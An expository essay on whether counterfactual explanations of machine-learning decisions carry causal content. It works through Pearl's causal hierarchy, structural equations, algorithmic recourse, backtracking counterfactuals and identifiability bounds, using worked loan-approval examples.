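# Whether Counterfactual Explanations of AI Models Are Causal When the True Counterfactual Is Never Observed

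## The claim, the missing evidence and the terms needed

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision is a statement of what would have had to be different about a case for the model to decide otherwise. Suppose a bank uses a model, a program that takes an applicant's record and returns yes or no, and the model turns someone down for a loan. The bank then tells the applicant, "had your income been higher, the loan would have been approved". Researchers in explainable machine learning, the field that tries to make such models understandable to people, have built many programs that produce such explanations. These programs usually produce a second record that differs from the applicant's in only a few entries and for which the same model returns yes.

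The bank's sentence sounds causal because it names income as what made the difference. But it describes a case nobody saw, since the applicant applied with one income and got one answer. The lack of an observation is awkward for researchers who rank counterfactual explanations above all others because of their causal content.

### The claim and the concession

Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, a survey of methods that explain models in causal terms, describe three levels of interpretability. At the statistical level, an explanation answers questions such as how seeing x would change one's belief in y. At the interventional level, it answers "what if" questions. At the counterfactual level, the highest, it answers "why" questions. They credit this ranking to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics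 of causality. They place most older explanation methods at the statistical level, arguing that these methods deal only in correlations.

That last placement is less exact than it looks. One of the older methods in the survey is LIME, which explains a single decision by altering the input in many small ways, recording the model's output for each altered copy and fitting a simple model to the results. Altering an input and recording the output is an intervention, regardless of where the survey places LIME.

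In discussing evaluation, Moraffah and colleagues restate the claim conditionally, saying that an explanation truly explains if it is a counterfactual and its makers took causal relationships into account when generating it. They concede that they see no way to measure whether a generated explanation rests on causal relationships, because counterfactuals have no ground truth, meaning no correct answer to compare the explanation with. Counterfactual form doesn't show that an explanation is causal, since "Had your surname been shorter, the loan would have been approved" has the same form as the bank's sentence.

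Researchers commonly test counterfactual explanations on a German file of 1,000 loan applicants, loan records from the American company LendingClub from 2007 to 2011, and COMPAS, a collection of records on reoffending in the United States. None of these datasets contains the correct counterfactual explanation for anyone. There may also be more than one correct explanation for the same person. For example, a rejected applicant might have got the loan with more income or with less debt. Researchers therefore score explanations on substitute measures, such as how few entries in the record they change.

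*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the survey's complaint again, this time about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It finds that counterfactual claims about these models are still "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the paper that the survey cites for its levels, ranks questions rather than explanations. Applied to loans, the causal hierarchy looks like this:

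- Association, P(y | x): do people with higher incomes get loans more often?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): if somebody raised applicants' incomes, would more of them get loans?
- Counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′): would this applicant, refused on this income, have got the loan on a higher one?

The term do(x) means that somebody set X to x from outside, rather than observed it there. In the counterfactual expression, yₓ is the outcome with X set to x, while x′ and y′ after the bar are the applicant's actual income and the answer the applicant received. The supposition that X is x contradicts these facts, but they still count as evidence about the applicant.

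Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top of his causal hierarchy because they subsume the other levels. Someone who can say what would have happened had a product's price been twice its current value can also say what will happen if the seller doubles it. Information from a lower level does not answer questions at a higher one. Sales records do not show how customers would react to a new price, and a controlled experiment does not show how the people who took a drug would have done without it, because nobody can rerun the experiment with those same people untreated.

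Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe an imaginary group of patients for whom the three levels give different answers about one drug. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Only resistant patients ever have high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients who have it. Among patients who take the drug, the resistant ones live and the rest die. The drug looks very effective in the records, where 74% of those who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% would survive if doctors gave it to everybody, and 40% would survive if they gave it to nobody. Of the patients who did not take the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it, which neither comparison shows. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate this figure because they wrote the rules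 of the example. They point out that no conceivable experiment in a real hospital could sample it, since the patients are dead.

The hierarchy therefore ranks questions by how much one has to know to answer them. A correct answer to a counterfactual question is worth more than a correct answer to a question about association, but addressing the harder question does not make an explanation correct. The survey's claim and its concession both arise because counterfactuals go beyond what records and experiments contain, which places them highest in the hierarchy but also means that records and experiments cannot confirm them.

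### How to compute a counterfactual

Pearl's tool for such questions is the structural causal model, a set of equations that fixes each variable from its direct causes and from background factors. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues give, it consists of

- the variables inside the model, V;
- the background factors, U, whose values come from outside it;
- one function for each inside variable, vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Vᵢ and uᵢ for its background factors;
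- a probability distribution over the background factors.

The background factors represent whatever differs between people or situations and has no equation in the model. Once their values are set, the equations determine every other variable.

To represent an intervention, written do(X = x), one deletes the equation for X, puts the constant x in its place and leaves all the other equations alone. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), a paper on advice for people whom a model has turned down, compares this to an idealized experiment in which a single factor changes and the change spreads along the causal pathways. A counterfactual needs the same operation, but for one particular individual. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, compute it in three steps, which they call abduction, action and prediction:

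1. Infer the background factors from the observations about this case.
2. Change the variable, by replacing its equation with the supposed value.
3. Recompute the outcome from the changed equations and the background factors of step 1.

Their example is a student called Joe, who spends some time in an after-school program, does some homework and sits an exam. They measure all three in standard deviations above the average, and the equations are

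homework = 0.5 × program + U_H

score = 0.7 × program + 0.4 × homework + U_Y

Joe's values are 0.5 for the program, 1 for homework and 1.5 for the exam. We want to know what Joe would have scored with twice the homework. Step 1 gives U_Y = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. Step 2 sets homework to 2. Step 3 gives 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9, so the extra homework would have raised the score from 1.5 to 1.9.

Two features of this calculation matter for explanations of models. First, the answer is specific to Joe, because the calculation keeps the 0.75 by which he outperforms what program time and homework would predict, perhaps because of talent or a quiet room at home. An experiment that set homework to 2 for all students would produce an average score of 0.8 in this model, which would be a badly wrong estimate for Joe. Second, the calculation doubles Joe's homework without changing anything upstream of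 it, such as his time in the program. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) describes this as bending the course of history minimally.

If the observations do not determine the background factors, for example because nobody recorded Joe's homework, then step 1 gives a probability for each of their possible values, and step 3 gives an expected score.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 1.9 is only as reliable as the equations. If the weight on homework is 0.1 instead of 0.4, U_Y becomes 1.05 and the model still reproduces Joe's actual score of 1.5 exactly, but the counterfactual score drops to 1.6. Data on many students could help to choose between the two weights, but could not show that Joe's own background factor would have stayed the same if his homework had doubled, which the method assumes. A structural causal model assigns a value to every counterfactual that can be expressed in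 it, whether or not its equations are right, so obtaining a number is no evidence that the number is correct. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) notes that a counterfactual can be mathematically defined and still be impossible to test by experiment.

### One outcome per unit

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this obstacle the "fundamental problem of causal inference". A unit u, such as a person, a plot of land or a machine, can receive either a treatment t or a control c. It has a potential outcome for each, Yₜ(u) and Y_c(u), and the effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference Yₜ(u) − Y_c(u). Only one of the two outcomes occurs, so nobody ever observes the difference.

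How serious this problem is depends on the unit. Holland's first example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one and then takes a test. The child cannot go through the same year again with the other course. Holland's other example is a room with a light switch. Most people would say they know what happens with the switch on and with it off, because they have tried both. Holland agrees, but points out that this confidence rests on assumptions and would fade if the light had been flickering for no apparent reason beforehand. One assumption is temporal stability, meaning that the response does not depend on when one tries. The other is causal transience, meaning that the first trial does not change how the unit responds to the second. Where both are plausible, one can expose the same unit to c and then to t and take the difference between the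 two responses. Laboratory scientists also use pairs of units so alike that one can stand in for the other.

Another remedy is statistical. Researchers assign many units to t or c at random, and the difference between the two group averages estimates the average effect. If effects vary much between units, though, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to a particular unit. This limit is serious here because a rejected applicant wants an explanation of one decision. Holland considers the assumptions behind all these remedies usually untestable, though careful work can make them believable.

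### Three counterfactuals about one applicant

The bank's sentence can be about the model, the applicant's record or what would have happened in the world, and Holland's problem affects these three readings very differently.

A *prediction counterfactual* is what the model would have output for this case had a given input or internal value been different. For the applicant, that means raising the income entry, leaving the rest of the record as it is and checking whether the answer changes to yes. Anyone who can run the model can observe this. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses a fixed, deterministic predictor in its loan example. Such a program behaves like Holland's light switch, because the same record gets the same answer whenever it is run and the first run doesn't affect the second. (A model that picks its output partly at random needs the same random draws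 both times.) The three steps become trivial, since the program is the equation and the record holds all its other inputs. The survey's concession is too pessimistic for prediction counterfactuals. The German loan file has no column for the model's answer to a changed record, but a researcher who has the model can fill one in by running it once more for each applicant.

Joshi and colleagues extend their doubt even to questions about what a language model would have output for the same prompt, but they are less skeptical in their own worked example. In it, a prompt got a model to comply with a harmful request, and a change to the model's internal values would have made it refuse. They accept that this kind of evidence supports the claim for that one run. It does not show that the same change would work on other prompts, and such experiments do not settle what the changed values represent.

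An *input counterfactual* is what the input would have been had some fact behind it been different. If the applicant had earned more last year, other entries besides income would probably have changed too. Karimi and colleagues observe, for example, that people with higher salaries also save more. Access to the model doesn't reveal these changes, because the equations that connect salary with savings describe how people live. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) therefore treats the true causal model behind an applicant's features as unknown. Most of the applicant's background factors, such as thrift or a parent to support, are not on file either. We can also observe only one version of the applicant's last year, just as we can observe only one version of the fourth-grader's school year.

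These two counterfactuals are easy to confuse because the same words can describe either. Moraffah and colleagues give as a typical causal question whether a system would have made the same decision had an applicant had different protected features, such as race or gender. If this means changing the gender entry, running the model again answers the question. If it means that the applicant had lived as a person of another gender, perhaps with a different work history and salary, the model can't be rerun until somebody supplies the record that life would have produced. The bank's sentence about income is ambiguous in the same way. A rerun can confirm that the model approves a certain changed record, but not that the applicant would have had that record.

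An *outcome counterfactual* is what would have happened to the person or in the world had something been different. For example, would this applicant have repaid the loan if the bank had made it? A bank sees repayment only from people it lent to. It could lend at random for a while to estimate how many similar applicants repay, which is Holland's statistical remedy, but that wouldn't show whether this applicant would have repaid. Approval can also be an outcome counterfactual if a loan officer can overrule the model. Rerunning the model on the changed inputs then shows only what the officer would have seen on the screen, and whether the officer would have approved the loan can no longer be observed. If the model's decision is final, the rerun is enough to establish whether the applicant would have been approved.

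## Whether a changed input that flips a decision answers a causal question

If a bank's model rejects a record with an income of 40,000 and approves the same record with an income of 50,000, the bank has learned something about its model. Some researchers go further and place counterfactual explanations at the top of the causal hierarchy. They argue that counterfactual questions are at the highest level and that a counterfactual explanation answers such a question, so it has more causal content than any other kind of explanation. The first premise comes from Pearl. Whether the rest of the argument holds depends on what a program computes when it produces an explanation and on what supports the result.

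### What Pearl ranks

Moraffah and colleagues credit Pearl with arguing that counterfactual explanations are the way to reach the highest level of interpretability. Pearl does not make that argument in the 2018 paper they cite, which ranks questions by level. His examples of top-level questions include whether aspirin stopped a headache and whether Kennedy would be alive had Oswald not shot him. He mentions explainable AI once, in a list of research areas concerned with making machine learning cope with changed conditions, and does not discuss programs that look for changed inputs.

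The attribution has some basis. Pearl writes "Why?" next to the counterfactual level, and holds that explanations require finding the mechanism between a cause and its effect, which in turn requires counterfactual analysis. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, goes further and names the lack of explainability as one of three obstacles that causal modeling can overcome. But even if explanations require counterfactual reasoning, it doesn't follow that every sentence in counterfactual form is a good explanation. According to both papers, one can compute a counterfactual only from a model made of functional relations, such as structural equations, or from known properties of such a model.

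A counterfactual sentence can be true without being causal. *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023), a philosopher's analysis of counterfactual explanations, gives the example of writing the word "party". If you had not written the "a", you would not have written "party", but writing the "a" did not cause you to write the word, because it is part of writing it.

Moraffah and colleagues also justify their ranking by saying that older explanation methods cannot estimate how altering a feature, or a component of the model, would change the model's predictions. Even if that were true of all the older methods, it would only show that a method which can estimate such changes belongs on the second level, with the other "what if" questions. A third-level method must also use what actually happened in a case to infer its background factors, as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell did when they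 inferred Joe's 0.75 from his exam score. Some methods that the survey counts as causal calculate only a second-level quantity, the average output when a neuron is set to a chosen value (E[y | do(x = α)]) minus a baseline.

For a fixed, deterministic model, the levels of association, intervention and counterfactual hardly differ when the question is about a complete changed record, x′. The share of approvals among past records identical to x′ is an association. The model's answer when somebody types in x′ is the result of an intervention. The answer this applicant would have received with x′ is a counterfactual. All three give the same yes or no, because the output depends only on the record. The answer can correctly be called counterfactual, but typing in the record is enough to get it. The levels do differ when the question is about a single entry. Applicants who earn 50,000 tend to have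 more savings too, so their approval rate differs from the rate that would result if somebody changed the income entry to 50,000 on every record and left the savings entries alone.

### The rank of a question and the support for an answer

Pearl describes answering causal questions with an "inference engine" that takes assumptions, a question and data as separate inputs. The engine produces a recipe for calculating the answer, an estimate, and a measure of how well the data fit the assumptions.

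In Pearl's example, somebody wants to know the effect of a drug on recovery, and assumes that gender influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, and that nothing else does. The recipe is

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, gender) × P(gender),

that is, take the recovery rate among drug-takers of each gender and weight it by that gender's share of the population. With enough data the estimate can be very precise. The measure of fit, however, is empty. These assumptions have no consequences that the data could contradict, so the data can neither refute nor corroborate them, and the estimate is only as good as the assumptions. If some third factor, such as age, also affects who takes the drug and who recovers, the question stays on the second level and the answer is wrong.

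If the assumptions and data do not determine an answer at all, Pearl wants the inference engine to report failure. A program that always returns a counterfactual explanation never reports this failure.

The level of a question therefore doesn't show how well anyone can support an answer to it. The bank can answer a first-level question by counting approvals by income, and be nearly certain of the result. It can also answer a third-level question, such as what savings this applicant would have had on a higher salary, possibly without any evidence.

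### The search for the nearest input

Most programs that make counterfactual explanations descend from a method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed as a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected. Martens and Provost had earlier explained why a model labeled a website as adult content by finding words whose removal would change the label. Wachter and colleagues extended the idea to records such as loan applications. Given an applicant's record x, a model f and a desired output y′, their method looks for the record x′ that minimizes

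λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output and the second is the distance from the original record. The program increases the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where k runs over the entries in the record. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values for entry k and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in an entry that varies a lot between people. This distance also favors changing few entries, which makes the result easier to put into words.

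The formula has no term for how one entry affects another. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they naively treat the variables as independent, and their definition of a counterfactual explanation includes the condition that "all other variables had remained constant". They give two reasons. First, explanations can help people find mistakes in their records, and a typing error in someone's income entry does not change their savings. Second, accurate causal models are hard to build. One of their test models predicts diabetes from entries that include age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and they doubt that a company could work out how these depend on each other and explain it to the public.

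They also say that their explanations describe what a model's output depends on, whether or not the model is right about the world. For example, if someone trusts only Capricorns, then "had you not been a Capricorn, this person would not have trusted you" correctly explains the trust, although star signs have no effect on character. This is a prediction counterfactual, a more modest claim than the survey later made for such explanations.

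A reader could easily read too much into the result of one of their tests. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and the score on the LSAT, the entrance exam, using a dataset known to produce bias against Black students. For one Black student with an LSAT score of 28 and a below-average prediction, the search found that the prediction would have been average "if your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'". This is good evidence that the network uses race. But the changed record keeps the student's earlier grades, and the method does not estimate what grades or exam score this student would have had as a white person.

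The same kind of search can find a barely visible change to a photograph that makes a model label it differently. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues describe it as essentially a counterfactual by another name. They suspect that the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real images, and conclude that a changed input should come from a possible world and be close to the original.

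The search leaves out abduction, one of Pearl's three steps, so it does not infer any background factors behind the applicant's savings. It changes entries directly and recomputes the model's output without updating the other entries. It also runs in the opposite direction from causal inference. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025), which compares counterfactuals in causal inference and explainable AI, explains this difference using if-then statements. Researchers in causal inference choose the "if" (the patient takes the drug) and estimate the "then", while those in explainable AI choose the "then" (the bank approves the loan) and look for an "if" that produces it.

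### One applicant and several answers

Suppose a model approves a loan if

0.5 × income + savings ≥ 40,

with all amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 15 scores 20 + 15 = 35, and the model refuses the loan.

If only the income entry changes, it has to rise to 50, since 25 + 15 = 40. Whether the search returns this record depends on how distance is measured. If incomes typically differ from the median by 12 and savings by 4, raising income by 10 gives a distance of 10/12 = 0.83 and raising savings by 5 gives 5/4 = 1.25, so the search changes income. If savings typically differ by 8, raising them by 5 gives only 5/8 = 0.63, so the search changes savings instead, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

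Now suppose that income affects savings, according to

savings = 0.3 × income + U,

where U is the applicant's background factor, standing for thrift, rent and everything else that matters. Abduction gives U = 15 − 12 = 3. To find the income that would have been enough, we put this equation into the model's rule:

0.5 × income + 0.3 × income + 3 = 40,

so the income is 37 / 0.8 = 46.25. At that income the applicant would have had savings of 16.875, and the score would have been exactly 40.

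But savings = 0.1 × income + 11 fits the applicant just as well, because 4 + 11 is also 15. Under this equation, the income has to be 29 / 0.6 = 48.33. In general, if each extra thousand of income changes savings by b thousand, the applicant needs 5 / (0.5 + b) thousand more income. The number b can be negative, for example if the better-paid job is in an expensive city.

| Savings if income changes | Income needed | Savings at that income |
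|---|---|---|
| stay at 15 | 50 | 15 |
| 0.3 × income + 3 | 46.25 | 16.88 |
| 0.1 × income + 11 | 48.33 | 15.83 |
| −0.1 × income + 19 | 52.50 | 13.75 |

Apart from rounding, the bank's model will approve all four of these records, so rerunning it can't show which equation is true. The choice of equation still matters to the applicant. If the bank trusts the 0.3 equation and names an income of 46.25, but the 0.1 equation is true, savings will reach only 15.63, the score will be 38.75, and the applicant will be refused again. The nearest-input answer of 50 isn't a safe upper limit either, because in the expensive city an income of 50 comes with savings of 14 and a score of 39, which is also too low for approval.

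Records of other applicants could help choose between the equations, but Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level of the hierarchy almost always leave questions on higher levels open.

### Recommending actions

*Algorithmic recourse* is advice to a person on how to get an unfavorable decision reversed. Wachter and colleagues list this among the uses of their explanations, along with helping people to understand a decision and to contest it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argue that for this purpose a nearest input is the wrong thing to look for, because it describes a record to end up with and does not tell the applicant what to do. They propose to recommend actions. In place of the record with the smallest distance, one looks for

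the cheapest action do(X = a) after which f(record) = yes,

and works out the record after the action with the three steps. With the 0.3 equation, the action is to raise income to 46.25, and the increase in savings comes about by itself. The nearest-input answer would have sent the applicant after another 3.75 thousand of income for no reason.

The argument is sound, but it makes the advice depend on the equation for savings, which rerunning the model cannot confirm. The causal model is needed only when changing one entry would affect others. Suppose the applicant raises savings to 20 directly, with a gift from a relative. This replaces the savings equation, so it doesn't matter whether the weight on income was 0.3 or 0.1. As long as savings do not affect income, the score will be 40. For this change, the nearest-input search and the causal calculation agree, and running the model is nearly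 enough to check the advice.

An applicant can also partly test such advice by following it and observing the new savings once their income has risen to 46.25. The result is evidence about what happens after a raise this year, but it does not quite show what would have happened with a higher income last year, because the rent may have gone up in the meantime or the applicant may have become more careful with money. Treating the two outcomes as the same again requires Holland's assumption of temporal stability.

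Shmueli and colleagues also point out that a predictive model uses whatever correlations its training data contain, so a counterfactual explanation can recommend a change that has no causal effect on the real outcome. For example, a model might score applicants with a landline higher because people with landlines repaid more often in the past. Getting a landline would then flip the decision without making the applicant any more likely to repay. The three steps don't remove this problem if the goal is still to get the model's approval. The predictions about the applicant's future record and the model's output can both be correct even though the recommended action has no effect on repayment, which is the outcome the bank cares about.

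### Causes of the model's output

Shmueli and colleagues write that counterfactuals in causal inference concern causal relationships, while those in explainable AI concern correlations. They also write that a counterfactual explanation describes what causes the model to produce a prediction. The two statements are compatible if the correlations are between people's features and their outcomes in the training data, and the causation is inside the program. If changing the landline entry from no to yes changes the output, the entry has caused the output, even if having a landline doesn't help people repay debts.

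Baron defends this kind of causal content and sets aside causation in the world that the model represents. The defense uses the philosopher James Woodward's definition, under which X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Y (or its probability) while all the other variables stay fixed. Baron's example is Sara, who is 25, has an income of 60,000 and savings of 20,000, and cannot get a loan. The search finds three changes that would each have got her the loan: 4,000 more income, 4,000 more savings, or being six years younger. In each case one entry changes, the rest stay fixed and the output flips, so income, savings and age all count as causes of the refusal. The definition requires holding everything else fixed, which is the same step that makes nearest-input search questionable as an account of Sara's life.

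A program often has to change several entries together to flip the output. Baron treats such a group as a single variable, so the group is a cause and each entry is part of a cause. Since any successful search flips the output by changing some group of entries, Baron concludes that counterfactual explanations always provide some causal information about the model.

This guarantee allows a cause to include features that have no effect. In another version of the example, Sara would have got the loan had she been six years younger and lived in Carlton instead of Fitzroy. Suppose the model ignores the suburb. Changing age and suburb together still flips the output, so the suburb is part of a cause under Baron's definition. Changing the suburb back to Fitzroy and rerunning the model would show that the suburb change was unnecessary. A search that finds the nearest input avoids this mistake, because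 changing a feature the model ignores adds distance without helping to flip the output. Wachter and colleagues rely on this property when they treat a change of race in the nearest record as evidence that the model uses race. A search that stops at a good solution without finding the nearest one may still include changes to features the model ignores.

Preferring near inputs can also hide causes, which is Baron's main criticism. The explanation leaves out changes that are larger than necessary, although the entries involved may also be causes. Baron imagines an applicant, Alex, whose race affected the decision, and a dishonest bank that defines distance so that a change of race always counts as further away than any other change. Every explanation Alex receives is true, but none mentions race. Wachter and colleagues also warn that an explanation that omits race is no evidence that race was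 irrelevant. A list of nearest inputs can therefore support a complaint about discrimination, but it cannot show that the bank did not discriminate.

Baron proposes giving people two lists, one with all the causes of the output and one with practical suggestions. Compiling the list of causes requires testing every group of entries over all their possible values. A record with 20 entries has 1,048,575 such groups, and Baron leaves open whether the computation is feasible. For a fixed model, though, this is a problem of computing time. Everything on the list can in principle be observed, unlike the savings Sara would have had on a different career path.

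### Counterfactuals that keep the causal laws

So far, supposing a change has meant replacing an equation. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes an alternative that keeps all the equations and lets the background factors differ from their actual values. The name refers to tracing a supposed change back to earlier causes that could have produced it.

In the loan example, let income be its own background factor, with a value of 40, and let savings be 0.3 × income + U, with U = 3. We want to know what the model would have output had savings been 20.

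- With an intervention, income stays at 40 and the score is 20 + 20 = 40.
- With backtracking, something must account for the higher savings. If the applicant was thriftier, with U = 8, income is still 40 and the score is again 40.
- If the applicant was no thriftier but earned more, income must have been 56.67, since 0.3 × 56.67 + 3 = 20. The score is then 48.33.

There are also endless combinations of more thrift and more income. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* points out that several sets of background factors can satisfy the same equations and the same supposition, and that the result may differ from the result of an intervention. Backtracking therefore needs a further rule for how near, or how probable, each alternative background is, and no record of the applicant supplies one.

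*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains the change in the background factor as uncertainty. We do not know the factor's value, and we consider what would follow if it had been different. This change should not be treated as another intervention. The same paper shows that one can move gradually from permitting backtracking to forbidding it by holding more variables fixed. In the example, if income is held at 40, savings can reach 20 only through greater thrift.

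With many variables, unrestricted backtracking can change too much. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that it may revise factors that have nothing to do with bringing about the supposed change. The paper therefore separates the choice of which factors may change from the choice of how they change. For instance, an explanation of a loan refusal might allow the applicant's job to differ, but not their age.

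The right reading depends on why someone asks. An applicant about to receive 5,000 from a relative wants to know the result of an intervention. A loan officer who wonders how this applicant could have ended up with savings of 20,000 is asking a backtracking question. The nearest-input search does not distinguish between the two questions. The readings differ only when some entries affect others. If none do, each entry is its own background factor, and changing the entry by hand gives the same record as changing the factor behind it.

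### Whether a true causal model would settle the answer

Moraffah and colleagues say explanations are hard to evaluate because the ground truth is missing. In *Position*, which calls explainable AI "causality in disguise", Karimi (2026) replies that the ground truth is the system's true structural causal model, which exists but is hard to get.

Karimi sorts explanation methods by the questions they address and assigns each kind of question to one of Pearl's levels. Questions about the data, such as what produced their distribution, are observational. Questions about how a model turns inputs into outputs are interventional, and questions about why it made a particular decision are counterfactual. Karimi places nearest-input search on the counterfactual level, which is the highest, and LIME on the interventional level, which is the second, whereas Moraffah and colleagues place most older methods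 on the first. This disagreement about a well-known method is a reason not to treat a method's level as a mark of quality. Both classifications sort methods by the question their makers had in mind, not by how often the answers are right.

The paper also offers two theorems. The first is that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six of Karimi's questions (two for each level). This follows almost directly from the definitions, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as the one the true model gives. The second is that the true model is also necessary, since any other model gets at least one of the six answers wrong. The proof assumes that any two different causal models under consideration disagree on at least one of the questions, and the conclusion follows immediately from that assumption. Karimi denies that the result is an empty tautology and compares the true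 model to the best possible classifier in statistics, which nobody has but everybody tries to approximate.

This is useful as a definition of the target, but it does not show that every question about a decision requires the full model. The theorem establishes that a wrong model fails on at least one question, but not which one. In the loan example, a bank with a completely wrong equation for savings can still say correctly that its program approves an applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 15. Karimi allows for this in practice, writing that the amount of causal knowledge required depends on what the user wants to do, and that correlations may be enough to detect patterns or biases.

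The definition also depends on the interventional reading of the counterfactual, because Karimi counts an answer as correct if it matches the result of abduction, action and prediction. Backtracking can give a different answer from the same equations. Even if the bank knew for certain that this applicant's savings equal 0.3 × income + 3, it would have to decide what "had your savings been 20" means before it could say whether the score would have been 40 or 48.33.

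## What mathematical proofs say about testing counterfactuals

In the loan example, several equations for savings fitted the applicant equally well, and rerunning the bank's program could not show which one was true. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved the extent to which records of other applicants or data from experiments can help answer such questions.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

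Bareinboim and colleagues compare causal models that contain the same observed variables. Two models agree on a level of the hierarchy if every question on that level has the same answer in both. If every model that agreed with the true one about interventions also agreed with it about counterfactuals, the third level (counterfactuals) would *collapse* into the second (interventions). A scientist could then run every possible experiment, build any model that reproduces the results, and use it to answer counterfactual questions correctly, even if its equations were wrong.

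The causal hierarchy theorem states that the levels almost never collapse, meaning that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse. Models with a collapse do exist, just as the number 0.5 exists even though a random draw between 0 and 1 has zero probability of hitting it exactly.

The proof constructs alternatives to the true model. To separate the first two levels, it starts with a system whose variables are related and builds another in which a single background factor produces all the variables and none affects any other. Both systems produce the same records, but in the second, intervening on one variable doesn't change the rest. To separate the second level from the third, the proof finds two settings of the background factors under which a variable responds differently to an intervention, and swaps the two responses in a small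 share of cases. With the right swap, every experiment still gives the same result, but some counterfactual answers change.

The theorem implies that some higher-level questions stay open, but data may still answer many others. It also concerns people who have data but lack the equations. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who knows the mechanisms can compute any counterfactual, and that levels can collapse when a relationship is deterministic. The bank's program meets both conditions because the bank has the code and the output depends only on the record. The theorem is therefore no reason to doubt prediction counterfactuals, but it does apply to how people's savings depend on their income.

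Using a larger or better-trained model doesn't remove the limit. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) points out that it applies to neural networks too. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves it for world models, programs that predict the result of an action, such as where a boat will end up if it steers a certain way in an unseen current. In the simplest case, a background factor U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome under the first action is U. Under the second action, it is U in one world and 1 − U in another. In both worlds, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under either action, so no amount of data can distinguish the two worlds. But if the first action gave 0.9, the second action would have given 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other. Even a generative model that reproduces all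 the data perfectly has this problem, because relabeling its random numbers separately for each action can change its counterfactuals without changing any prediction. The same is true of text generators, which is why the choice of noise model matters for them.

### One trial and two worlds

Suppose the bank runs a randomized trial among applicants it has turned down. A lottery decides who takes a budgeting course, and everyone applies again a year later. The bank approves 70% of those who took the course and 40% of those who didn't. Each applicant belongs to one of four groups, and here are two worlds that differ in the size of the groups:

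| Group | With the course | Without it | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | approved | refused | 30% | 60% |
| Harmed | refused | approved | 0% | 30% |
| Approved either way | approved | approved | 40% | 10% |
| Refused either way | refused | refused | 30% | 0% |

The course could harm someone by taking up evenings they would have spent earning money. In World A, 30 + 40 = 70% succeed with the course and 0 + 40 = 40% without it. In World B, 60 + 10 = 70% succeed with the course and 30 + 10 = 40% without it. The trial gives the same result in both worlds, and would still do so with another million applicants.

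The exchange from the proof turns World A into World B. It pairs 30% of applicants, drawn from those approved with or without the course, with the 30% who are refused either way, and exchanges their outcomes without the course. The first group is then approved only with the course, and the second only without it.

The difference is large for an explanation of a single decision. Suppose a participant did not take the course and was refused a second time, and the bank says, "had you taken the course, the loan would have been approved". This is true of half the people in that position in World A and all of them in World B. Among participants who took the course and were refused, nobody would have been approved without it in World A, and everybody would have been in World B. Bareinboim and colleagues give a similar example in which a trial finds that a treatment has no effect on survival. In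 one world a patient who took it and died would have died anyway, and in another the same patient would certainly have lived without it.

The trial does narrow the possibilities. Let a be the share approved either way. Then

- helped = 0.7 − a
- harmed = 0.4 − a
- refused either way = a − 0.1

No share can be negative, so a lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and the share helped lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Worlds A and B are the two ends of this range. Tian and Pearl published the general bounds in 2000. If p₁ is the success rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without it, a trial alone gives

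max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

Researchers often assume that the treatment harms nobody, which they call *monotonicity*. Under this assumption, a is 0.4 and the share helped is exactly 0.3. The trial data give no reason to choose 0.3 over 0.6, because they are equally consistent with the treatment helping 60% of people and harming 30%.

Other data can sometimes test the assumption. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) restates the full version of Tian and Pearl's formula, which also uses records of people who chose for themselves. Suppose that applicants of the same kind decide for themselves outside the trial whether to take the course, and 90% of them get approved. At most 10% can then belong to the group that gets refused either way, so a is at most 0.2 and the course helps at least 50%. This rules out World A.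 It also rules out monotonicity, because if the course harmed nobody, the approval rate could not exceed the 70% that results from sending everyone on it. The bank can draw these conclusions about pairs of outcomes that nobody ever sees together, provided that the applicants inside and outside the trial really are alike.

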